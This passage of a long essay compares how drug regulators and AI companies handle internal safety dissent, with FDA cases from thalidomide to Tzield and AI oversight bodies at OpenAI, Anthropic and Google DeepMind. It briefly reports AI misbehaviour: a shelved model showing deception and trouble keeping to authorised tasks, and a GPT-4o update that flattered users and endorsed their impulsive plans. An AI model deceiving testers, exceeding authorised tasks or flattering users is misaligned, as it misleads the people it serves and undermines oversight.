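| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation | Briefings and reports from management | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, from its own staff | Staff reports on abilities and safeguards | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
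| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google DeepMind, from its senior staff | Internal safety assessments | Review the assessments; no clear veto |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power of these bodies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it, a power that a drug trial's committee does not have. But the committee's directors depend on managers for their information, much as Ranbaxy's directors did. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped one.

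Anthropic's officer resembles the EU's qualified person, except that company policy rather than law created the post. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for describing an executive risk role, and no other company they assessed scored above 25%. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held the post in 2025, and his stake in the company's success was far larger than Weinblatt's in Merck. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better insulated from financial interest, since its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. It elects a majority of the board but does not decide on launches.

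None of these bodies has anything as definite as an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. The many ways an AI model may deceive its testers are harder to count than deaths in a trial, and a company that fixes one number in advance may train its models to pass that test. But without a measurable threshold, a committee under commercial pressure can call almost any result acceptable.

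### Two delays in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

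This is the closest AI counterpart to the torcetrapib decision, because the company gave up a planned launch over a bad test result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the outcome itself, whereas Pfizer's executives first saw the numbers after outsiders had recommended stopping. The case shows that OpenAI's leaders would act on a poor result, but not whether either of its committees could have forced them to. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop staff from using the model, while Pfizer told its trial doctors the same day to stop giving patients torcetrapib. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

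Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

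Here the leaders chose to wait before any test required them to. Such a choice has an advantage over a stopping rule, which can respond only to harms that someone has thought to measure. The decision also came early enough to affect training, whereas a decision about release comes after the company has built the model. But the effect may be small. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate partly reflects how little one company's pause changes while smaller-scale research continues.

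A voluntary delay also gives employees little to rely on. If an Anthropic tester gets a worrying result after training resumes in January, the November decision will not entitle her to another pause. She will have to persuade Amodei and his colleagues again, when they may have more to lose by waiting.

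## Drug regulators who overruled their own safety scientists

A regulator's scientists do not work for the company whose product they assess, so they should find it easier to object than the company's own testers do. In 1960 and 1961 a new reviewer at the FDA, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market. Four decades later the agency's managers overruled or sidelined scientists who warned about three other medicines.

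### Frances Kelsey and the 60-day clock

Doctors in more than 20 countries were already prescribing thalidomide, often for morning sickness, when the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. By law, Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. But a reviewer could declare the application incomplete, and the 60 days would start again when the company resubmitted it. In recollections published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, says that a letter declaring an application incomplete had to list specific deficiencies, and that staff got a reminder on the 59th day.

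A chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, reviewed the application with Kelsey, and any one of the three could hold it up by objecting. All three found problems. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in the company's translations. Kelsey thought many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were testimonials rather than studies.

Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after taking the drug for some time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen it but had not mentioned it to her. In May she wrote to him that the company had to prove the drug safe and that it had not been forthright. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Murray called her letter "somewhat libelous" and phoned her boss, Ralph Smith, to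 ask whether the FDA would reconsider it. Smith told him the agency backed her.

The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask what months of exposure might do to a fetus. She had no evidence of harm and later called her objection theoretical. Merrell lacked proper evidence of safety and offered a warning label instead. On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. Worldwide, about 8,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States.

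Kelsey could hold out because she did not have to show that thalidomide was dangerous, and because delay hurt the company, which was missing Christmas, its best season for selling sedatives. But she could block only the drug's sale, and Merrell had already given it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed research, telling some of them not to bother much with records. The FDA did not learn how many doctors had it until April 1962. About ten of the 17 American cases came from these supplies.

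### David Graham and Vioxx

Once a drug is on sale, delay helps the company because patients keep taking it while officials argue. A scientist who wants to restrict the drug has to persuade the office that approved it. David Graham was associate director for science in the FDA's safety office when Merck published the VIGOR trial of its drug Vioxx in November 2000. He began a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, to find out how dangerous Vioxx was in ordinary use.

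The researchers used the records of about 1.39 million Californians who had taken Vioxx or a related painkiller between 1999 and 2001. Among these patients they found 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. They matched each case with four other patients of the same age, sex and region, and compared which painkillers the two groups had been taking. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) gives the results as odds ratios, which for rare events are close to relative risks:

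| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx up to 25 mg a day, against Celebrex | 1.47 | 0.99 to 2.17 |
| Vioxx above 25 mg a day, against Celebrex | 3.58 | 1.27 to 10.11 |
| Naproxen, against no recent use of such painkillers | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |

The naproxen result contradicted Merck's explanation of VIGOR, because a drug that protects the heart should have a ratio below 1.

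In August 2004 Graham prepared a conference poster that advised against prescribing high doses of Vioxx. He told the Senate that the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change this conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*). A manager in his own office recommended barring him from presenting the poster. *FDA, Vioxx* (Kozeny, 2004) quotes another message from that month, which advised telling Merck before the results became public so that it could prepare for media attention. Graham softened some wording but kept his main conclusion, and presented the poster on 24 August. At a meeting on 22 September, a safety office manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx because of the results of its own trial.

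At a Senate hearing on 18 November, Graham estimated how many Americans the drug had harmed. Estimates of this kind rest on a simple formula:

extra cases = normal rate of heart attacks × (relative risk − 1) × years of use

An FDA report on the Kaiser study had estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths. Graham used the risks from Merck's own trials to raise the estimate to between 88,000 and 139,000, and said that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died. That would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. He compared the total number of cases with two to four airliners crashing every week for five years.

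Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told the Senate Finance Committee that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a model based on assumptions. She pointed out that the same number of patients had died in both VIGOR groups, and that in Graham's own study low-dose Vioxx looked about as risky as naproxen and diclofenac, another common painkiller.

Her doubts about the total were reasonable. Most patients took 25 mg or less, and for them the formula multiplies by 0.47 (1.47 − 1). The confidence interval allows anything from zero to 1.17, so the toll from low doses could have been anywhere from nil to two and a half times the estimate. The Pink Sheet's *FDA/Kaiser Study Revises Cardiovascular Risk For Merck's Vioxx* reports that Graham's team also had to correct its data because it had misapplied its criteria for including patients. After the correction, the risk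 on Vioxx at any dose was 1.34 times that of people who had not recently taken such painkillers.

That figure has held up well. *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies* pooled many studies and also found a ratio of 1.34 for heart attacks on Vioxx, with a much narrower interval (1.22 to 1.48). The ratio for diclofenac was 1.38, which supports Kweder's point that Vioxx was not unique, but the ratio for naproxen was 1.06.

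The argument about the national toll did not affect Graham's advice on high doses, for which his evidence was stronger. Kweder replied that since 2002 the label had recommended against using the high dose for more than five days. Graham said the label change had made no difference to how often doctors prescribed it.

Some officials went beyond scientific criticism. Steven Galson, acting head of the FDA's drug centre, told reporters that Graham's work was "junk science". According to Mother Jones, he also emailed an editor at *The Lancet*, which was considering the paper, to question the integrity of the data, a suspicion that proved baseless. The journal published the study online in January 2005.

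### Andrew Mosholder and antidepressants for children

Mosholder, a child psychiatrist, had spent ten years in the FDA division that approves psychiatric drugs before he joined the safety office. While reviewing GSK's trials of Paxil in children, he noticed suicidal behaviour among the events the company had labelled "emotional lability". The FDA asked GSK to explain. In May 2003 the company sent figures showing more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on the drug than on placebo, and Mosholder's former division asked him to investigate whether other antidepressants had the same effect.

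Mosholder told the U.S. House of Representatives that by December 2003 he had found serious suicidal events to be 1.9 times as common on antidepressants as on placebo in trials on depressed children. He planned to present this at a public advisory committee meeting on 2 February 2004. On 6 January, Russell Katz, the head of the psychiatric drugs division, phoned him to say that someone else would present the trial data because Mosholder had reached a different view from the division's.

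The managers had a scientific reason for caution, because some of the events might have been self-harm without any wish to die. The FDA had arranged for experts convened by Columbia University to reclassify the events. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said the data "were not ripe" and that people could die if the agency wrongly discouraged treatment, according to California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children*.

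The FDA did disclose part of the signal. At the February meeting, one of Katz's deputies showed data with an excess of suicidal events, and Katz mentioned that some reviewers already considered the link established. But the committee did not hear Mosholder's analysis in detail or his recommendation to discourage most use of these drugs in children. He was there to speak on another subject and had a prepared answer in case a member asked about his findings, but nobody asked.

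The Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004), a letter from its chairman, Charles Grassley, describes two attempts to change what Mosholder would say. Someone drafted milder recommendations and told him he might be able to present his analysis if he accepted them. The Office of New Drugs also wanted him to present "reporting rates", the number of suicidal events reported to the FDA divided by the number of prescriptions. He refused both. Most harms are never reported to the FDA, so the rates would have made the drugs look much safer than they were.

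A newspaper revealed the dispute the day before the meeting. In March, agents from the FDA's internal affairs office questioned Mosholder about the leak, and he denied being the source.

The Columbia experts finished their classification in July. Using it, the FDA found that the risk was 1.8 times as high on antidepressants as on placebo, almost the same as Mosholder's figure. In September the FDA showed both analyses to its advisers, who voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, and it ordered one in October. *Suicide in pediatrics* gives the rates as 4% on antidepressants and 2% on placebo, with no completed suicides.

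The FDA could defensibly override Mosholder's recommendation and wait for better data. But the agency suppressed his analysis by keeping it from the advisers, who were there to debate this kind of disagreement. It could have let him speak in February and explained why his managers disagreed, much as it did in September.

Temple's fear of warning too strongly was not foolish either. Some researchers blame the boxed warning for a fall in treatment and a rise in suicidal behaviour. Goodman and Storch (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, support the warning but note that most of the evidence on its effects is only correlational. (Wayne Goodman chaired the advisory committee.)

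### David Ross and Ketek

The FDA kept its advisers from knowing that a study of the antibiotic Ketek (telithromycin) was unreliable. In 2001 the agency had declined to approve the drug without more evidence on its safety, including possible liver damage. The drug's maker, now called Sanofi, then ran a trial, Study 3014, with more than 1,800 doctors and about 24,000 patients. Anne Kirkman-Campbell of Alabama, the doctor who enrolled the most patients, had invented many of them and later went to prison for fraud.

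FDA inspectors discovered the problem in late 2002, but in January 2003 the agency presented Study 3014 to an advisory committee without mentioning the fraud. The committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. Ross, who had reviewed the drug's safety for the FDA, gave this account in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007, after leaving the agency. He added that inspectors had found serious violations at nine other sites.

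FDA managers replied that they could not discuss an open investigation in public, and that they had not relied on Study 3014 when they approved Ketek in April 2004. They had relied on smaller trials and on reports from countries where millions of people had already taken the drug. An open investigation may justify withholding a suspect's name, but the FDA could have left the study out of the meeting or postponed the vote. The foreign reports were a weak substitute for the study. Like the reporting rates that Mosholder refused to present, they can reveal a harm, but a small number of reports does not show that a drug is safe.

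By mid-2006 the FDA had linked Ketek to a dozen cases of acute liver failure, four of them fatal. In February 2007, the day before a congressional hearing, the agency withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses and kept it for the third, pneumonia.

### One office to approve and to restrict

Graham blamed the safety office's lack of power over the Office of New Drugs. He testified that the approving division regards a drug "as its own child" and reacts to bad news with denial. In his letter, Grassley called the two offices "separate but unequal", and one employee told his investigators that the safety office was the FDA's "unwanted stepchild". Staff also said the Office of New Drugs preferred safety reports without recommendations, because a written recommendation pressured it to act.

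At the hearing, Senator Max Baucus asked Kweder why the FDA should not have an independent safety office. She said the existing system worked very well and the two offices cooperated closely, but that she had no objection to an independent one. An office that considered only harms, however, might withdraw drugs that help many more people than they hurt.

A separate office would not have solved every problem. Graham's and Mosholder's managers in the safety office also disagreed with them, and Graham called such managers the second-greatest obstacle after the approving division. Ketek was not yet on sale in the United States when the FDA kept the fraud from its advisers, so nobody at the agency was defending an earlier approval.

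Graham also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to calling a gun unloaded because only 90 of its 100 chambers held bullets. The comparison misreads the statistics, because a result that just misses the 95% threshold does not mean there is a 90% chance that the drug is harmful. That chance also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand. But he was right that a threshold designed to keep useless drugs off the market protects dangerous drugs already on it. Trial monitoring committees avoid this problem by accepting weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

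When Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over marketed drugs in 2007, it left the final decision with the approving office.

### What FDA scientists said in surveys

Three disputes are too few to show how common such pressure was. The inspector general of the FDA's parent department surveyed the agency's drug reviewers for a report published in 2003. About 400 replied, a little under half of those asked. Among those who replied, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite doubts about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Two-thirds were at most somewhat confident that the FDA adequately monitored drugs already on sale.

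In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to 5,918 FDA scientists, not all of whom worked on drugs. Only 997 (17%) answered. Of those, 18% said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter information or conclusions in a scientific document. Forty percent said they feared retaliation if they voiced public health concerns publicly, and more than a third feared it even if they voiced them inside the agency.

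People with a grievance are more likely to answer such questions, so these percentages may be too high for the whole staff. If nobody who ignored the surveys had felt any pressure, the minimum would be about 8% of the reviewers in the inspector general's survey and 3% of the scientists, or about 180 people, in the later one.

At the Senate hearing, Kweder said an inspector general's report had confirmed that the share of approved drugs later withdrawn had stayed at 2.7% for decades. A steady rate is evidence against the charge that the FDA had begun approving drugs carelessly. But it is a poor measure of how managers treated dissenters, because a drug that stays on sale after managers overrule a warning is not counted as withdrawn.

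### Safety and product teams under one executive

AI companies also combine the two roles. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the head of its new products division would report to Sam Altman, the chief executive, who also oversaw research and safety. Google moved staff who work on responsible AI into Google DeepMind in April 2024, and moved the team behind its Gemini app there that October. At Anthropic, Jared Kaplan was both chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, so he helped lead the research that made the models more capable and helped decide whether they were safe enough to release.

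Safety staff who work beside AI developers see a model earlier and can get it changed. But the executives who settle disputes between the two groups also answer for the product's success. The FDA's Office of New Drugs risked only embarrassment if it restricted a drug it had approved, whereas an AI company that restricts a model loses revenue and may fall behind a competitor.

OpenAI has described one such decision in detail. In April 2025 it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April anyway, because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and wrote that releasing it had been "the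 wrong call".

The managers had heard the testers and had reasons for their choice, so they overrode the testers rather than suppressing them. Their mistake was similar to the one Graham complained of: they gave more weight to what they could measure than to an expert warning that lacked numbers. They corrected it much faster than the FDA did with Vioxx, partly because a company can replace a model on its own servers within days, and partly because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the model. Extra heart attacks among millions of older patients are much harder to notice, and slightly worse medical advice from a model would be too.

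OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was not numerical. That brings its testers closer to Kelsey's position, but the law let her delay a drug's approval herself, while they still have to convince the executives who want to launch.

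## Written dissent and formal appeals

An FDA scientist overruled by a manager can put the objection on record and appeal the decision. The agency created its current appeals process in 2009, after the disputes over Vioxx and children's antidepressants. In 2016 a senior official used it to challenge the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal childhood disease, and the agency later released most of the documents from the appeal.

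### The file and the appeal

Each discipline on an FDA review team writes its own signed review. Under a federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025), the file on any significant decision must contain the recommendations of individual employees, including supervisors, and any serious differences of opinion. Anyone working on the matter may add a signed memo of personal views, which nobody may alter or remove afterwards. Staff memos kept outside the file have "no status or effect".

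A manager who overrules the reviewers writes a separate memo explaining why. An employee in the FDA's drug centre who still objects can send a "dispute statement" to the official one level above the decision-maker, and can keep appealing one level at a time up to the centre's director. Under the FDA's Equal Voice policy, whoever decides the appeal should also sign the final decision on the drug, so a senior manager who overrules a reviewer should not leave a subordinate to sign the approval. The dispute statement may not contain new evidence, including new analyses of old data. A statistician who spots a pattern late must therefore take it back to the original decision-maker first.

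If the centre's director rejects the objection, the employee can appeal to the FDA commissioner under Staff Manual Guide 9010.1, which the agency issued in 2009. Any FDA employee, group or office may appeal, including those outside the centre, if the dispute is scientific and could significantly affect public health. They must appeal within ten days of the director's written opinion and explain the disagreement and its history, the possible harm to the public, and the remedy they seek.

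A board chaired by the FDA's chief scientist and made up largely of ombudsmen then has until day 60 to examine the case. Members from the centre in dispute stand aside. The board checks whether the centre followed its procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and let the objector speak at every level, but it does not decide who is right about the science. The commissioner has until day 90 to uphold the centre's decision or send the case back.

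The guide entitles both sides to a short written explanation but does not require the FDA to publish it. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish its reviews of a new drug, including any disagreements, soon after approving the drug. When a reviewer wanted to approve a drug but managers rejected it, publication is not similarly guaranteed.

### The evidence for eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscles make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contraction. They lose physical abilities in childhood and adolescence, and most die between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen (Exondys 51) to make muscle cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions, so that the cells could read the rest and produce a shortened but partly working protein. About 13% of patients have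 a mutation suited to this approach.

Sarepta's main trial had 12 boys, four of whom took a placebo for the first 24 weeks. The boys on the drug did not walk significantly farther in six minutes than those on the placebo. The company therefore relied on accelerated approval, for which it had to show an effect on a measure "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, in this case dystrophin.

A 2013 paper had reported a dramatic rise in the protein, but FDA staff found the tests behind it unreliable. Sarepta improved its methods with the agency's help, and muscle samples taken after about three and a half years of treatment contained on average 0.93% of the normal amount. Only three boys had usable samples from before treatment, so it was unclear how much of this protein the drug had produced. If the boys had started at 0.3% of normal, about a third of the measured amount was present before treatment.

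Sarepta then compared samples taken from 12 boys in another study before treatment and after 48 weeks. According to Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, their dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal amount, depending on how one treats values too low to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1%.

The review team unanimously recommended rejection. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, agreed, as did John Jenkins, the director of the Office of New Drugs. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, overruled them all on 14 July.

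### Unger's appeal and Woodcock's reasons

Unger appealed four days later. He accepted that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that eteplirsen raised it, but he doubted that such a small rise would help. He thought patients would need about 10% of the normal amount. He warned that approval would give families false hope, lead some to abandon other treatments, and lower the standard for later drugs. He also thought the dose was too small, because the drug appeared safe and animals given much more of it had responded far better.

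Woodcock called Sarepta's development programme "seriously deficient" and did not claim that the evidence was strong. She argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount of dystrophin. She thought the 10% figure came from older staining tests, which read about ten percentage points higher than the newer method, so a patient recorded at 10% might have had almost none. She also cited boys with a different mutation, who as a group keep walking about two years longer than others. Some of them naturally make traces of dystrophin. Among the boys in Sarepta's trial who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had declined less on a scale of motor skills. She concluded that a small rise in dystrophin could bring a small benefit, and that even six more months of walking would matter to a child.

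The boys with the other mutation are suggestive evidence, but they have had traces of dystrophin since birth, and the newer method found none in the four boys tested with it. The pattern in Sarepta's trial comes from about ten boys. When Woodcock chose the motor scale, she knew that the walking test showed no strong link.

Woodcock and Unger also disagreed about which mistake would be worse. She told the advisory committee that reviewers work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but think too little about rejecting a useful one, an error whose harm falls mostly on patients. She also expected a rejection to stop the research. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reports that Woodcock said Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and could not otherwise afford to keep studying the drug. A company's finances are not part of the legal test for approval. The commissioner,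 Robert Califf, wrote that this remark troubled him, but after questioning her he concluded that she had based her decision on the science.

### Borio's report and Califf's decision

Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, chaired the appeal board, which reported in three weeks. It found that Woodcock had been far more involved than a centre director normally is. She had leaned towards approval since 2014 and had brought the reviewers to between six and twelve meetings with patient groups. On 4 May, before seeing their draft reviews, she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug.

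When Woodcock circulated her own memo in July, she allowed only a few days for comments, and hardly anyone challenged her reasoning. One reviewer told the board that he or she knew the scientific literature well and could have contributed a good deal, but had seen no point in doing so. At least two members of the team had left the agency or were leaving. The board feared that Woodcock's conduct had "chilled scientific debate".

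The board nevertheless advised Califf not to send the case back. Unger had conceded that he had enough time to make his arguments, and Woodcock clearly knew his evidence. Unger's persistence weakened his appeal because it showed that he had been able to speak. The colleagues who had stopped speaking up had a stronger complaint about the process, but they had not appealed.

Borio's report also identified a gap in the rules. Under them, the centre's director judges disputes between other people, but here the director, Woodcock, was a party to the dispute. Nobody had formally reviewed Unger's scientific argument. Only Woodcock had ruled on it, in her own favour and outside any appeal procedure. She and Unger had agreed to skip the centre's expert panel, which might have taken another 50 working days. Neither expected the panel to change her mind. The board therefore went beyond its remit and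 urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not justify approval.

Califf upheld Woodcock's decision on 16 September, and the FDA approved eteplirsen three days later. He wrote that he would overrule a centre director only if the decision "could not be supported by the available data and information", according to BioPharma Dive. He later said in a speech, quoted in BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016), that a political appointee should not decide on individual products. This restraint is sensible, because a commissioner who can block a weak drug over the centre's objection can also force one through. But it does not justify doing without a panel of experts, who could have judged the science in his place.

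Unger and Borio did influence how Califf explained his decision. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* describes their emails about his draft. Borio complained that the draft never mentioned the 0.3% rise in dystrophin, and the final version acknowledged that the dispute was about whether the amount was large enough. Unger said that while writing his own review, he had found that the results of two tests on the same three boys' early muscle samples differed about tenfold. Woodcock had signed her memo without knowing this, and she had already told the board that nothing in Unger's appeal would have changed her mind.

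### What later trials showed

The FDA required Sarepta to test whether higher doses of eteplirsen worked better, but not whether it slows the disease. Ten years later the drug is still on sale under accelerated approval, and no trial has clearly shown that it helps patients. The European Union's regulator refused to approve it in 2018.

Unger's prediction of lower standards held up well. Sarepta developed two similar drugs for other mutations, Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45, and the FDA gave both accelerated approval because they raised dystrophin by about 1% of the normal amount. Unger had rejected Vyondys in August 2019, but Sarepta appealed through a separate process for companies, and a more senior official reversed him that December. The appeal gave Sarepta a fresh decision on the science, which Unger had failed to get in 2016.

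A nine-year trial of these two drugs then missed its main goal, a measure of mobility, as Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reports. The trial was the best test so far of Woodcock's theory that a little dystrophin helps, and the result did not support it. This does not prove that eteplirsen is useless, because a trial can miss a small benefit. Despite the result, Sarepta has applied for full approval of both drugs, citing the safety record and experience outside the trial. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026) gives 28 February 2027 as the FDA's target date for a decision.

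### The Elevidys overrides

Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys is a single infusion that uses a virus to carry a shortened dystrophin gene into muscle cells. The FDA's biologics centre, directed by Peter Marks, reviewed it. In the first randomised trial, of 41 boys, the treated group did not do significantly better on a scale of motor skills, though those aged four and five seemed to benefit. Staff recommended rejection because they doubted that the amount of shortened dystrophin in a boy's muscles predicted how well he would do. An advisory committee narrowly favoured approval, and in June 2023 Marks overruled the staff and granted accelerated approval for four- and five-year-olds.

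The next trial, with 125 boys aged four to seven, missed its main goal that October. Treated boys scored 0.65 points better on a 34-point scale than those on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Marks gave more weight to secondary measures, such as how quickly boys could stand up from the floor, which favoured the drug. In June 2024 he extended the approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. Reviewers and two of his senior officials had objected in writing. Their statistical objection was strong, because a trial with many secondary measures will often produce a few good results by chance.

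In the first half of 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. Sarepta paused shipments in July at the FDA's request and resumed them within days for patients who could walk. In November the agency added a boxed warning about liver injury and restricted the drug to patients who can walk, reversing part of Marks's 2024 expansion of the approval. Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can make the treatment safer for older patients with more advanced disease. It expects 12-week results in early 2027 (Sarepta, 2026).

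The staff had objected mainly that the benefit was unproven, and they did not predict these deaths. But liver injury was already a known risk, and an uncertain benefit does little to justify a lethal side effect. A formal appeal would have met the same obstacle as Unger's. The FDA's procedure gives the biologics centre's director 30 days to rule on a dispute before it can go to the agency's board, so Marks would have judged objections to his own decisions.

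### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

Woodcock and Marks were career officials. Califf told CBS News that career staff traditionally make 99.95% of the FDA's decisions about individual products. Under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025, political appointees intervened more often and several times blocked products that the staff wanted to approve or at least review.

The approval of Forzinity (elamipretide) fits the older pattern. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed it for Barth syndrome, a rare inherited disease that weakens the heart and other muscles. Its randomised trial had only 12 patients and missed its main goals. In briefing papers for an advisory committee, FDA reviewers questioned the evidence. The committee voted 10 to 6 in October 2024 that the drug worked. The agency rejected Forzinity in May 2025, then granted accelerated approval in September because patients' knee muscles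 had grown stronger. The public could read the reviewers' doubts almost a year before the approval because the FDA publishes these papers before committee meetings, but outsiders usually see the internal reviews only after approval.

In February 2026 the biologics centre refused to review Moderna's application for a new flu vaccine. Vinay Prasad, then its director, had overruled David Kaslow, the head of the vaccines office, and other staff who thought the application worth reviewing, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*. Kaslow had explained his reasons in a memo. Prasad objected that Moderna had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose one even in people over 65, for whom US health officials recommend stronger vaccines.

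About a week after Moderna made the refusal public, the FDA agreed to review the vaccine. It is unclear how much Kaslow's memo contributed, because Moderna had also protested publicly and the press had reported the dispute. The outcome still partly reflected Prasad's concern, because Moderna offered to seek a more limited approval for people over 65 and to run another study in that age group.

The dispute over Tzield (teplizumab) is better documented. Sanofi's drug delays type 1 diabetes, and the company wanted to sell it to patients who had recently developed the full disease. In a trial, the drug helped young patients keep producing some of their own insulin. The review team unanimously favoured accelerated approval. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, objected at three meetings between October 2025 and April 2026. She worried about cancer, a dangerous build-up of acid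 in the blood, and the reactivation of a common virus. On 9 April she told staff she could not approve the application, and the FDA then missed its deadline so it could consult an advisory committee.

Prasad left the agency in April and Makary and Høeg in May, according to Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026). In June Høeg's successor, Michael Davis, reversed her decision and cleared the way for approval in patients aged 8 to 17. His memo, which the FDA published, states that Høeg left no written review of the safety findings or of the team's recommendation. Without a written review, he could not respond to her reasoning when he described her concerns.

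Davis was defending his own decision, and Høeg's worries had some basis. The FDA's virus specialists agreed that the drug could plausibly reactivate the virus, and recommended a boxed warning. A public committee meeting would have been a reasonable place to debate the risks. But the regulation on files applies to supervisors too, and the reviewers had nothing in writing to rebut. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) notes that a fast-track programme introduced under Makary had let political appointees overrule staff without documenting their evidence.

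FDA staff who opposed a looser policy on peptides could not take their objection to the agency's appeal board. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some people inject them in the hope of building muscle or healing injuries. In 2023 the FDA listed several as posing significant safety risks when pharmacies make them to order. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, wanted to ease the restrictions. The FDA regulates these ingredients through rule-making and enforcement policy, and its appeal guide excludes disputes about both. Drug centre staff can take a policy dispute as far as their director, but the board does not hear objections to policies that affect many products.

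In the Moderna and Tzield cases, the dissenters wanted the product to move forward. A procedure that protected only warnings would not have protected Kaslow or the Tzield team. It would also make every written objection look like a vote against approval, which might discourage staff who support a drug from recording their doubts about one risk.

### What a written objection can achieve

Written dissent did not stop Woodcock or Marks, and Unger's appeal did not change the decision. The Tzield reviewers prevailed only after Høeg had left. Their written record still helped, because Davis could read eight signed reviews and reports from several specialties and act within weeks. If the team had objected only in meetings, he would have had to ask for the work again.

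The public file also lets outsiders check both sides' written arguments against later evidence. Anyone can now compare Woodcock's argument about small amounts of dystrophin with the failed trial of the related drugs. For her override, she had to publish 13 pages of reasoning that critics could criticize in detail. Høeg avoided having to do this while in office, and her successor wrote the only detailed official account of her decision.

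Published reviews also let researchers count disagreements. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the files of all 174 novel medicines approved from 2011 to 2015. TechTarget reports that 42 of the files contained at least one disagreement, and that 12 (6.9%) contained a dispute over whether to approve the drug at all. The count excludes drugs the FDA rejected and objections that staff never wrote down. Unwritten objections matter because reviewers can stop arguing during a review. By her own account, Woodcock spent the eteplirsen review trying to bring the team round to her view, and most of them had stopped arguing by July.

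The format of the file can also hide disagreement. TechTarget notes that the FDA has moved towards publishing a single integrated review instead of separate ones. A combined document is easier to read, but it may reduce a statistician's objection to a sentence in a summary that someone else wrote.

### Minority views at AI companies

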